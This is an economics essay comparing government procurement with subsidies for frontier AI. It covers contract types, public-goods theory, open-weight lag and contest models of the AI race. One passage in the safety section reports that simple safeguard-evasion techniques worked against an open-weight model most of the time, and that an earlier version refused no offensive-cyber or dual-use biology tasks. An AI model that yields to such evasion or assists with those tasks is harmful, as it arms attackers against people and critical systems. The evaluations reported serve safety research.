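# Public procurement versus subsidies for frontier AI development

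## What is the choice between buying and subsidising?

Governments have two broad ways of paying for a technology that does not exist yet. In procurement, a government pays a supplier to deliver a system, or to do the research towards it, and gets contractual rights in return. With a subsidy, a government bears part of a developer's costs, through money, computing power or tax relief, and the developer keeps the result. Governments have long used both for technologies such as weapons, medicines and spacecraft. They now face the same choice for frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The developers that train these models pay for most of the work with private money.

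Suppose a government has a fixed budget and wants a frontier system that is both capable and safe. It can commission the system from one supplier, which some economists recommend as a way to calm a race between developers. Or it can pay part of the costs of several competing developers and hope that at least one succeeds.

Governments have more options than buying and subsidising. The US federal government spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 mechanisms for spending such money and describes the boundaries between them as often blurred. Three questions distinguish most of them: whether the government pays for a result or for a cost, who bears the loss if the work fails, and who owns and controls what is produced.

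### What the government pays for and what it gets

Paying for results gives the stronger incentive, because the developer loses money if it fails. But the developer has to finance itself until the payment arrives, usually at a higher interest rate than a government would pay, so capable teams without much cash may stay out. Clancy and colleagues point out that this can lower the overall chance of success even if each remaining entrant tries harder. The problem should be especially serious for frontier AI, because developers have to pay for computing power long before they receive any reward.

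Procurement can pay for a supplier's costs rather than for results, as subsidies often do. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, allows contract types ranging from firm-fixed-price to cost-plus-fixed-fee (*16.101 General*). Under a firm-fixed-price contract, a supplier whose costs overrun must generally finish at a loss or default, as the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* explains. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the allowable costs and adds a fee agreed at the start. Agencies seldom buy research at a fixed price. Under the regulation's *Part 35*, which covers research and development, cost reimbursement is usually appropriate because nobody can specify the work precisely or estimate its cost with much confidence. So under a typical research contract, the US government pays the supplier's costs and bears most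 of the loss if the research fails, much as it would with a grant.

The two differ mostly in purpose and rights. US agencies may use a contract only when they mainly want to acquire something for the government's own direct benefit or use. When they mainly want to support research for some other public purpose, they should use a grant or a cooperative agreement. Under the U.S. Code (*31 USC 6304*), an agency that makes a grant also does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. A contract lets the government ask for more, but nothing in the standard data clauses requires a research contractor to hand over technical data, so each contract must list what the government wants. A government that wanted a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) or its test records would presumably have to name them in the contract.

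International trade law defines subsidies broadly. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, the financial contributions that can count as subsidies include grants, loans, equity infusions, tax credits, and government-provided goods or services other than general infrastructure. Free or cheap computing time falls into the last category, unless a public computing centre counts as general infrastructure.

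### The main instruments

Prizes are an extreme form of paying for results, with entrants bearing the risk of failure. An absolute prize goes to whoever meets a technical target, such as the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. A relative prize goes to whoever does best, such as the $2 million that DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted 27 US federal prize competitions for AI and cybersecurity in 2024, worth a total of just over $36 million, far less than it costs to train a frontier system. Prizes can also come before a purchase. Mayhem, a program that finds and patches software flaws, won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and later earned its makers military contracts worth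 $8 million and $45 million.

An advance market commitment, or advance purchase commitment, is a promise to pay a set amount for each unit sold of a future product, until a fund runs out. Donors used one worth $1.5 billion for a pneumococcal vaccine. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) explain it as a solution to a hold-up problem. Once a supplier has sunk money into research and factories, a buyer can bargain the price down, so a supplier who foresees this doesn't invest. A credible promise made before the investment removes that worry. For AI, the equivalent might be a fixed payment for each use of any model that passes a stated test. The supplier bears the risk of failure and keeps the product, so the commitment creates the incentives of a purchase even though the payment is a subsidy.

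In pre-commercial procurement, an EU method, public buyers pay several competing suppliers at once for research and development. The suppliers design solutions, build prototypes, then develop and test a limited set of first products, and the buyers drop some suppliers after each phase. According to the European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement*, suppliers keep the intellectual property, buyers keep some rights to use and license the results, and any large-scale purchase is separate. Judged by ownership alone, this looks rather like a subsidy. Buyers who want the intellectual property for themselves can use a different form of research procurement.

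A research and development contract pays for work towards a goal and sets a budget, a timeline and deliverables. For example, NASA signed a $247.5 million contract with Lockheed Martin to design and test the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft. The government carries more of the risk than it would with a prize, but it can write reporting duties and rights of use into the contract.

A compute grant gives a developer computing time whether or not the resulting model is any good. The developer keeps the model, and the government has influence only through the conditions it attached to the grant. With an equity stake, the government becomes a part-owner that shares the profits and losses and may get a vote on large decisions. Owning shares in a company does not entitle the owner to use its products, so the government might still have to buy access to the model. If the government pays the market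 price for its shares, the stake is closer to an ordinary investment than to a subsidy.

Clancy and colleagues say that which of these a government can use depends on whether officials can describe the problem, specify a solution well enough to verify it, and identify capable teams in advance. They give AI safety as an example of a problem that officials can describe without being able to specify a solution: an official may know that AI systems pose risks but have no test for a "verifiably safe" one. In their scheme, being unable to specify a solution rules out absolute prizes, advance market commitments and ordinary procurement contracts. The government can still use research contracts, joint ventures and DARPA-style programmes if it can identify capable teams, and relative prizes if it can't.

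Taken literally, this means that a government can buy only work towards a safe frontier system, not the system itself. That seems a bit too strong, because Clancy and colleagues treat the answers as matters of degree, and a buyer can test many capabilities even where it has no good test of safety. But the argument is still a reason to doubt any proposal in which the government orders a finished system.

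### How many developers, and how to pay them

A government must also decide how many developers to fund. It can buy from one supplier or from several, as EU buyers do, and it can subsidise one firm or several, which gives four options.

| | One developer | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | The government commissions a system, or research towards it, from one supplier, as NASA did with the X-59. | The government pays competing suppliers for research and keeps rights of use, as in pre-commercial procurement. |
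| Subsidise | The government bears part of one developer's costs, for instance through a compute grant to a national champion. | The government spreads grants, computing time or tax credits over many developers, and each keeps its own model. |

People who debate the subject usually compare buying from one developer with subsidising several. These options differ in both how the government pays and how many developers it funds, which makes the arguments easy to misapply. If the worry is that the state will have no say over a powerful system, the remedy is contractual rights, which a government can have with one supplier or with four. Funding more teams addresses a different worry, that a single team may pick the wrong approach, and the government can do this just as well through contracts as through grants. Buying from several developers can therefore address both worries, but the usual comparison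 omits it.

Many developers may compete for an open prize even if the government pays only one of them. The chance of success depends on how many try, so open prizes belong in the "several" column.

Programmes do not always fit a single category. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) sort nine governments' efforts into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. A state can also build a system with its own staff, which is neither buying nor subsidising.

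### Two meanings of "best effort"

The phrase "best effort" turns up in two literatures that bear on this choice, with nearly unrelated meanings.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be excluded. For most public goods, contributions add up. For example, every factory that cuts its emissions makes the air a little cleaner. For a single best effort good, also called a best-shot good, only the largest or most successful contribution counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone on Earth is safe, and a second country's slightly weaker rocket adds nothing.

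In contract law, a supplier under a best-efforts contract promises to try but does not guarantee a result. The standard US wording is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.232-20 Limitation of Cost* (1984). The contractor agrees "to use its best efforts to perform the work" within the estimated cost. It must warn the government when it expects its costs over the next 60 days to take the total past 75% of the estimate. If the money runs out and the government does not raise the estimate, the contractor may stop even if the work is unfinished.

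The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* describes a looser and a tighter form of this promise. In the term form, the contractor must do a stated amount of work over a stated period, and earns its full fee by doing that work satisfactorily, whatever the results. In the completion form, the contractor normally has to deliver an end product, which may be just a final report, to earn the full fee. But it still promises only its best efforts at a defined task. If it can't finish within the estimated cost, the government can demand more work for the same fee but has to cover the extra costs. Agencies must prefer the completion form whenever they can define the work well enough.

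The two meanings can conflict in one argument. Suppose an adviser says the government should sign with one supplier because a frontier AI system is a single best effort good, meaning that one good system is enough for everyone. If the government signs a best-efforts contract, it has paid for an attempt. The public benefits only if somebody succeeds, and the supplier hasn't promised to succeed.

### Three tools from economics

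Three ideas recur in the theory of races and contests.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. It predicts what self-interested participants will do, even if another outcome would be better for all of them. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each can spend either 1 (light spending) or 4 (heavy spending). If they spend the same amount, each has an even chance of winning; otherwise the heavier spender wins. When both spend lightly, each can expect 5 − 1 = 4. But either could then switch to heavy spending, win for certain and get 10 − 4 = 6, so light spending by both is not an equilibrium. When both spend heavily, each can expect 5 − 4 = 1, and a developer that cut back alone would lose both the prize and the 1 it spent. Heavy spending by both is therefore the only equilibrium, although each could expect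 more if both spent lightly.

In that example the heavier spender always wins, which is too neat for research. A contest success function is the formula that turns the entrants' efforts into their chances of winning. The simplest one gives each entrant a chance equal to its share of total effort:

chance of winning = own effort ÷ total effort

A developer that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 30/40, or 75%, chance of winning. A modeller can allow for everyone failing by adding a number for the problem's difficulty to the bottom of the fraction. With a difficulty of 10, the developers' chances become 60% and 20%, leaving a 20% chance that nobody wins.

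To model when events happen, which neither tool does, economists use a hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a breakthrough or an accident, happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a developer has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year for a breakthrough, its expected wait is 1/0.2, or five years, and there is about a 37% chance that it will still have found nothing after five years. Because the rate is constant, past failure does not shorten the expected wait, so after four years without a breakthrough the developer can still expect to wait another five.

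### How to judge the options

A government comparing the four cells would care about the chance of success, speed, safety, public cost and control.

The chance of success is the probability that at least one developer builds a system with the capability the government wants. Clancy and colleagues say it depends on how many teams try, how able they are, how hard they work and in what direction. Speed is measured by the expected time until that happens, and it matters most to a government that thinks a rival is close. Safety concerns the chance that the system does serious harm, through its own behaviour or misuse. Safety is a separate criterion because a developer can reach the capability target sooner by skipping tests.

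Public cost is harder to measure than the budget suggests. If commercial returns already attract enough private capital, a subsidy may pay for work that developers would have done anyway. This is a serious possibility for frontier AI. A purchase can also pay for such work, but the government at least gets the right to use what it bought.

Control covers who may use the system and on what terms, who decides about its release, and who can stop it. A government that buys can negotiate for some of this control, while one that subsidises gets only the control it sets as a condition of the subsidy. A developer with plenty of private money can turn down a subsidy if it dislikes the conditions.

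These aims conflict, sometimes within a single instrument. A firm fixed price protects the public budget against overruns, but it gives a supplier that is losing money a strong incentive to spend less on anything the contract doesn't require. For a frontier system, that may well include much of the safety work.

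## Is a frontier AI system a public good that needs only one supplier?

The argument for commissioning a single frontier AI system often starts from the idea that it is a "single best effort" good. This term has a precise meaning in the theory of public goods, and frontier AI fits it only in part.

### How contributions combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed two other rules. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the contributions of n countries, and let X be the amount of the good that all of them can use.

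- Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in carbon emissions work like this.
- Under the minimum rule, also called the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch.
- Under the maximum rule, or best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If several teams look for a cure, patients need only the best one.

Contributions of 10, 6 and 1 give 17 under the sum rule, 1 under the minimum rule and 10 under the maximum rule. If the country contributing 1 doubles its effort, X rises to 18 under the sum rule and 2 under the minimum rule, but stays at 10 under the maximum rule.

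Under the maximum rule, any effort short of the best is wasted, so each country hopes that another will do the work. Under the minimum rule, a country that contributes less than the others lowers the total for itself as well, so it cannot free-ride, but it also gains nothing by contributing more than they do. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) shows that two countries under the minimum rule each match the other up to the most they would want to contribute, so both contribute the lower of the two limits. If one country's limit is 8 and the other's is 5, both contribute 5. To get more, the country with the higher limit would have to help fund the other's contribution.

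Many real cases lie between these rules. For those between the sum and the minimum, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the weighted sum of the contributions is their total. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the weighted sum is the minimum.

### When will one country pay for everybody?

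In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to countries, which have no world government to make them pay. He also added goods that countries supply by refraining from an action or by all doing the same thing. The table is a shortened version of the classification as reproduced in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016).

| Type of good | What supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
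|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, but enough countries must join |

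One country, or a small group, can supply a single best effort good, but whether it will depends on what the good is worth to that country or group alone. Suppose that a frontier system costs 90 and that everyone can use it once it exists. Country A values it at 100, B at 60 and C at 40. A builds it alone and gains 10, while B and C receive benefits worth 60 and 40 without paying.

If the values fall to 60, 50 and 40, the system is still worth 150 in total, well above its cost, but no country will spend 90 on something worth at most 60 to it. The three need a coalition or a common purchase. If they split the cost in proportion to their values, they pay 36, 30 and 24, and gain 24, 20 and 16. But C has a reason to hold out, because A and B value the system at 110 between them and would still gain by building it without C. C would then gain 40 instead of 16.

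If two countries are each willing to build the system, both may also wait for the other, leaving it unbuilt. Suppose A and B each value the system at 100 and it costs 90 to build. Each would build it for a gain of 10 rather than go without, but would gain 100 if the other built it. If they must decide at the same time without talking, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each builds with probability p. Waiting yields 100p on average, so a country is indifferent between building and waiting when p is 10%. The chance that neither builds is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

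This calculation helps with a disagreement about how reliably countries supply such goods. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* concludes that countries would be sure to raise the money to deflect a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, objects that single best effort goods still tend to be undersupplied, because leaders would rather have other capable countries pay. Both can be right. If deflecting the asteroid costs 90 and is worth 10,000 to each of two countries, p is 99.1%, and the chance that neither acts is below 1 in 10,000. Free-riding is a serious danger only when the good is not worth much more to any single country than it costs.

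### Best-shot goods in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on pairs of participants. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When the participants moved in turn, with one seeing the other's choice first, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under every rule. When they made sealed bids, their behaviour moved only part of the way towards the predicted outcome.

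The two-country example suggests why the order of moves would matter. If A moves first, it can decline to build, knowing that B will then build because it prefers a gain of 10 to nothing. If they move at the same time, neither knows which of them will build.

Unequal participants settle more easily who will contribute. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) had groups compete for a prize. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak players. Under the maximum rule, the strong players made most of the effort and the weak ones free-rode. Under the minimum rule, there was almost no free-riding, and all the players made similar efforts. Under the sum rule, everyone spent significantly more than theory predicted.

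So the theory predicts fairly well who pays, at least in small groups. The games are less informative about how many projects to fund, because under the maximum rule as Hirshleifer wrote it, a contribution of 10 always produces 10, whereas a research project can spend its whole budget and produce nothing.

### From asteroids to AI

Wulfsohn, writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to "friendly AI", meaning a safe artificial superintelligence, far beyond human abilities, that works to benefit humanity. Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead the work and split the problem into parts. The technical problems of giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control are, in isolation, a single best effort good, because one country could solve them for everyone. But a government that controls a superintelligence might keep the benefits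 for its own country or political allies. Preventing that requires mutual restraint, as the non-use of nuclear weapons does.

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like intelligence that can tackle any problem, as itself a single best effort public good. Only one country or coalition has to make the effort, and all countries benefit once the system is available. They inferred that a coalition of governments such as the EU should drive AGI development through public procurement rather than leave it to private technology companies. They accepted that this would amount to nationalising AGI, but thought it could reduce misuse and stop private monopolies from capturing the profits. They cited AI Impacts on AGI as a public good, although Wulfsohn had applied the single best effort label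 only to the technical safety problems.

Even if AGI were such a good, their conclusion would need a further premise about values and costs. Countries need a coalition when the system's combined value to them exceeds its cost but its value to any single country does not, as in the example with values of 60, 50 and 40. Frontier AI doesn't currently seem to fit this case, since several private companies already pay for most of the work.

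The paper's claim that AGI is a public good is also in tension with its model of the race. Naudé and Dimitri model the race for AGI as winner-takes-all, and they warn that the winner could get a "potentially world-dominating technology" and suppress its rivals. A winner can take everything only if it can keep others from using what it has built, in which case the system is not a public good. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that a coalition of governments would choose to share its AGI with everyone. That might be a good reason for public ownership, but AGI would then be a public good because of the policy, so its status as a public good could hardly be the argument for the policy.

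### Access and computing power

Economists call a good excludable if somebody can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses these two properties to sort goods into four types. An oil reserve is both excludable and rival, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A satellite network is a club good because its owner can shut people out, but one more user takes little from the rest. A stable climate is neither excludable nor rival, so it is a public good.

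Most frontier systems are closer to the satellite network than to the climate. Their developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through an interface they control, so they can charge for access or refuse it. Anthropic, for example, at first let only trusted defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated software attacks on its own, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Everyone who uses that software gains when its makers repair it, so a closed model can yield a public benefit without being a public good itself. States can also restrict access. Blomquist and colleagues point to the US moves of January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology, which could divide countries into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

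Running a model is also rival, because computing power used for one customer is unavailable to others. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity within three days. Asteroid defence is non-rival, since deflecting an asteroid takes the same resources however many people it protects.

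The worked example changes a good deal if A can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay. With the same values of 60, 50 and 40, A can build the system for 90 and charge B 40 and C 30. A then gains 40, and B and C gain 10 each, without anyone having to form a coalition. Private developers finance frontier AI in roughly this way. But a seller may shut out users who can't pay the price, even where serving them would cost little. A government can buy access for those users without commissioning a new system.

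Exclusion also raises a security concern that asteroid defence does not. Everyone is glad when any country deflects an asteroid, but Wulfsohn expects other countries to see a country developing superintelligence as a serious security threat. If A's system gives it a military advantage over B, A's success may have negative value for B, and adding up the values of A, B and C no longer measures a common benefit.

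### How far do published models trail the frontier?

Open-weight models come much closer to being public goods. Once the weights are published, the developer can't choose who uses them, and one person's use doesn't leave less for anyone else. But users still need hardware, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so most people would depend on a company to host it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, says Moonshot might want that because publishing the weights opens up computing capacity that others have already built.

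If only published models are free for all to use, the maximum rule has to run over those models alone:

X (public) = the best of the published models

The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind is a measure of how far frontier AI is from being a public good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, because developers may have reached these scores earlier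 with models they kept private.

Other measurements also put the gap at a few months. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about three months for October 2025. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

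A government that wants its citizens to have a very capable model can therefore wait about three to six months and get one free, apart from the cost of running it. This weakens the public-good argument for commissioning a system, though not every argument for it. A few months may matter a great deal in defence. Developers also have no obligation to keep publishing their weights, and Moonshot's commercial reasons for doing so could change.

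### Safety and the least careful developer

Many people who call AI a public good mean its safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a statement in which AI experts at an international dialogue in Venice asked the world "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This is easier to defend than the claim that AI systems are public goods, because everyone is safer if nobody releases a dangerous system, and no one can charge for that safety. Blomquist and colleagues expect developers to spend too little on safety because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while the benefits go to everyone.

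Different parts of safety follow different Hirshleifer rules. Methods for making models safer follow the maximum rule if their inventors publish them, because others can then adopt the best one. Using these methods is closer to the minimum rule, because one developer that releases a capable model without safeguards can expose everyone to harm, however careful most others are.

GLM-5.3 may be an example. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques for getting around its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against the Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also criticized Z.ai's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or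 dual-use biology tasks. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of some months, but it couldn't stop another developer from publishing a model with similar abilities.

A strict minimum rule would overstate the problem. A careless developer with weak models can't do much damage, and other companies' precautions still prevent accidents with their own systems. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Hirshleifer's weighted formula probably fits better, with a heavy weight on the least careful of the capable developers and smaller weights on the others.

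Even so, a government that pays one supplier to build an exceptionally safe system raises only one developer's contribution to safety, and probably not the lowest. For weakest-link goods, Barrett recommends universal minimum standards and, in some cases, help for countries that can't afford to meet them. Procurement can support such standards if the government publishes the safety methods it paid for, or if many developers want its contracts enough to accept its conditions. In laboratory games, groups of two or three usually keep the lowest contribution high, but larger groups often fail, which suggests that standards will need enforcement as more developers reach the frontier.

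### One payer or one supplier?

Naudé and Dimitri propose a coalition to pay for the work, but neither their proposal nor the maximum rule determines how many suppliers the coalition should hire. The rule compares finished results, and nobody knows before the work starts which team will produce the best one. A second attempt can therefore be worth paying for even if the public ends up using only one system.

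The worked example leaves this out because it assumes that 90 buys a working system for certain. Suppose instead that an attempt costs 30 and has a 60% chance of success. The first attempt is then worth 0.6 × 150, or 90, on average to the three countries, which value the system at 150 in total. A second attempt made at the same time helps only if the first fails, which has a 40% chance of happening. If the two teams' chances are independent, the second attempt adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 150, or 36, which is more than it costs, but it adds nothing if both teams would fail for the same reasons. If each attempt cost 90, the coalition would only break even on its first supplier and would lose money by hiring a second alongside it.

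## Who enters a race in which everyone pays and one wins?

A second attempt can help only if a second developer decides to make one. Before committing money, a developer has to weigh the prize against its own costs and its rivals' likely spending. Economists model this decision as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears its own costs and only the winner gets the prize. Election campaigns are an example, because losing candidates don't get their money back.

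Naudé and Dimitri based their case for public procurement on a contest in which every team pays and only one wins, in a 2018 discussion paper that a journal published in 2020. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had suggested that a race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. Naudé and Dimitri asked what determines the number of teams and how a government could change it.

### Why only the strongest team enters

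The model has two teams, which choose how much effort to put into research. If team 1 chooses x₁ and team 2 chooses x₂, team 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = a₁ × x₁ ÷ (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

Team 2's chance has the same form. Here a₁ is the highest chance of success team 1 could reach with its technology and knowledge, however much it spent, and b₁ represents the difficulty of the research. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Team 1 pays c₁ for each unit of effort, whether or not it wins.

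Most economic models would have each team maximise its expected profit, p₁ − c₁x₁. Naudé and Dimitri assume instead that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will accept any expected profit that isn't negative. Since more effort always improves its chance, the team goes on spending until its expected profit is zero:

a₁x₁ ÷ (b₁ + x₁ + x₂) = c₁x₁

Dividing by x₁ and rearranging gives

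x₁ + x₂ = a₁/c₁ − b₁

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side team 1's competition coefficient, which is the total effort by both teams at which team 1 breaks even. Team 1 stays out if team 2's effort already reaches that total, and otherwise makes up the difference.

Suppose a₁ is 0.4, a₂ is 0.3, and both teams have a c of 0.005 and a b of 20. Team 1's coefficient is 0.4/0.005 − 20, or 60, and team 2's is 40. If team 2 starts with an effort of 40, team 1 adds 20 to bring the total to 60. Team 2 now expects a loss and cuts back to 20, so team 1 goes up to 40. Team 1's effort alone now equals team 2's coefficient, so team 2 drops out and team 1 goes up to 60. This is the only Nash equilibrium. Team 1 succeeds with a probability of 0.4 × 60/80, or 30%, and there is a 70% chance that nobody succeeds.

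The same reasoning applies to any number of teams. Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, and nobody enters if no coefficient is positive. If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can divide the total effort among themselves in any way.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large, because the problem is so hard. They note in support that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning, and they estimate that there are about six serious contenders. But their model predicts only one contender unless all six have exactly the same coefficient. Difficulty doesn't explain why only one team enters. If the research is equally hard for both teams, a higher b lowers both coefficients by the same amount, so team 1 remains the only entrant until b reaches 80, when neither team enters. A bigger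 prize doesn't bring in a second team either. Doubling it raises the coefficients to 140 and 100, and team 1 still races alone.

### What if the leader wants a profit?

The prediction that only one team will enter comes mostly from the assumption about what teams want. If a team spends until it breaks even, a weaker rival can't cover its costs. A team that wants profit stops spending before that point, so a weaker rival may still be able to enter.

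Naudé and Dimitri work out what happens if team 1 maximises its expected profit while team 2 still maximises its chance of winning. Team 1's best effort is then

x₁ = √((a₁/c₁) × (b₁ + x₂)) − (b₁ + x₂)

With no rival, team 1 would put in √(80 × 20) − 20 = 20, instead of the earlier 60. Team 2 breaks even at a total of 40, so it can now enter. In equilibrium, team 1 puts in 15 and team 2 puts in 25. Their chances of success are 10% and 12.5%, so the weaker team is more likely to win. The chance that either team succeeds falls from 30% to 22.5%, even though there are now two teams instead of one.

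This is their Proposition 2. In the text before the model, they state the reverse, that more teams compete when the strongest one maximises its chance of success. The mathematics supports the proposition.

Naudé and Dimitri do not treat the case in which both teams maximise profit, but the same formula covers it. Both teams enter, with efforts of about 19 and 9, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 21.6%. Difficulty now limits entry. In this example, team 2 enters only if b is below 45, because a harder problem leaves less profit to share. So the claim that hard research keeps the number of entrants small is better supported if teams maximise profit than under Naudé and Dimitri's main assumption.

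It isn't obvious which assumption fits frontier AI. A state laboratory or a founder with patient investors might care only about being first, while a company whose shareholders expect a return presumably cares about profit as well. In 2026, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Amazon and others were training large models, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which only one team enters.

### When the highest effort always wins

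Chance plays a large part in Naudé and Dimitri's contest but none in the standard all-pay auction, where the highest bidder gets the prize and the others lose their bids. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, count R&D races among its applications. In their model each bidder puts its own value on the prize. This value can also stand for ability, since a team that works more cheaply behaves like one that values the prize more. Ignoring the difficulty b, the prize in the example is worth a/c units of effort to each team, which is 80 for team 1 and 60 for team 2.

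No fixed pair of efforts is stable in this auction. If team 1 puts in 30, team 2 can win with 31, and the bidding goes up until team 2 gives up at 60. Team 1 could then win with almost nothing, which would tempt team 2 back. In equilibrium, the teams therefore choose their efforts at random. Team 1 picks between 0 and 60, while team 2 stays out a quarter of the time and otherwise picks from the same range. Any team with a value below 60 always stays out.

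On average, team 1 puts in 30 units of effort and team 2 puts in 22.5. Team 1 expects a surplus worth 20 units, equal to its advantage over team 2, and team 2 expects none. If the two valued the prize equally, their expected effort would add up to its full value, leaving no surplus for either.

The all-pay auction thus usually has two active competitors, whereas Naudé and Dimitri's main case has one. More can take part if there are several equally strong followers behind one leader. Baye and colleagues show that this case has many equilibria, and that expected total effort is highest when only one follower competes. With a leader at 80 and followers at 60, the expected total is 52.5 if one follower is active and about 51.1 if two are equally active. The difference is small, but it shows that a larger field need not mean more research.

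Sheremeta (2013) reports that people in laboratory all-pay auctions, as in other contests, bid significantly more than these equilibria predict, although overbidding is less regular when only two people compete. In tournaments that rank entrants by output, average effort is close to the prediction. According to a 2018 review by Sheremeta, most predictions about how behaviour changes with the rules also hold in the laboratory, including the discouragement effect, in which weaker players try less hard against a strong one. The theory therefore probably predicts who will hold back better than it predicts how much the others will spend.

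Overspending is a waste in most contests, but Sheremeta adds that a planner may welcome it in research, where other people benefit from the extra work. A government worried about a dangerous race has reason to discourage it. Developers in a race may spend more than Naudé and Dimitri's equilibrium predicts, because the teams in their model never spend so much that they expect a loss.

### Subsidising one team

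Naudé and Dimitri do not model a subsidy, so the calculations here extend their main case by treating one as a cut in a team's unit cost c, with the government paying the difference. The last column gives the government's expected bill as a share of the prize.

| The government pays | Who enters | Total effort | Chance that somebody succeeds | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Team 1 | 60 | 30% | 0% |
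| 25% of team 2's costs | Both, here with equal efforts | 60 | 26.25% | 3.75% |
| 40% of team 2's costs | Team 2 | 80 | 24% | 16% |
| 25% of team 1's costs | Team 1 | 86.7 | 32.5% | 10.8% |
| 25% of both teams' costs | Team 1 | 86.7 | 32.5% | 10.8% |

A 25% subsidy raises team 2's coefficient from 40 to 60, the same as team 1's. This gives team 1 a competitor but leaves total effort at 60, and team 2 is less likely to succeed with the same effort. The model doesn't determine how the teams divide the work, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 22.5%, if team 2 does it all, to 30%, if team 1 does. A 40% subsidy raises team 2's coefficient to 80 and drives team 1 out. The government then pays a subsidy that increases total effort but lowers the chance of success.

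Subsidizing the leader, team 1, works better but is expensive. Raising the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points costs 10.8% of the prize, so the subsidy is worthwhile only if success is worth more than four times as much to the public as to the team. Offering both teams an equal subsidy has the same effect as subsidizing team 1 alone, because team 2 still doesn't enter. A government that offers grants to every developer may therefore fund only the one that was already ahead.

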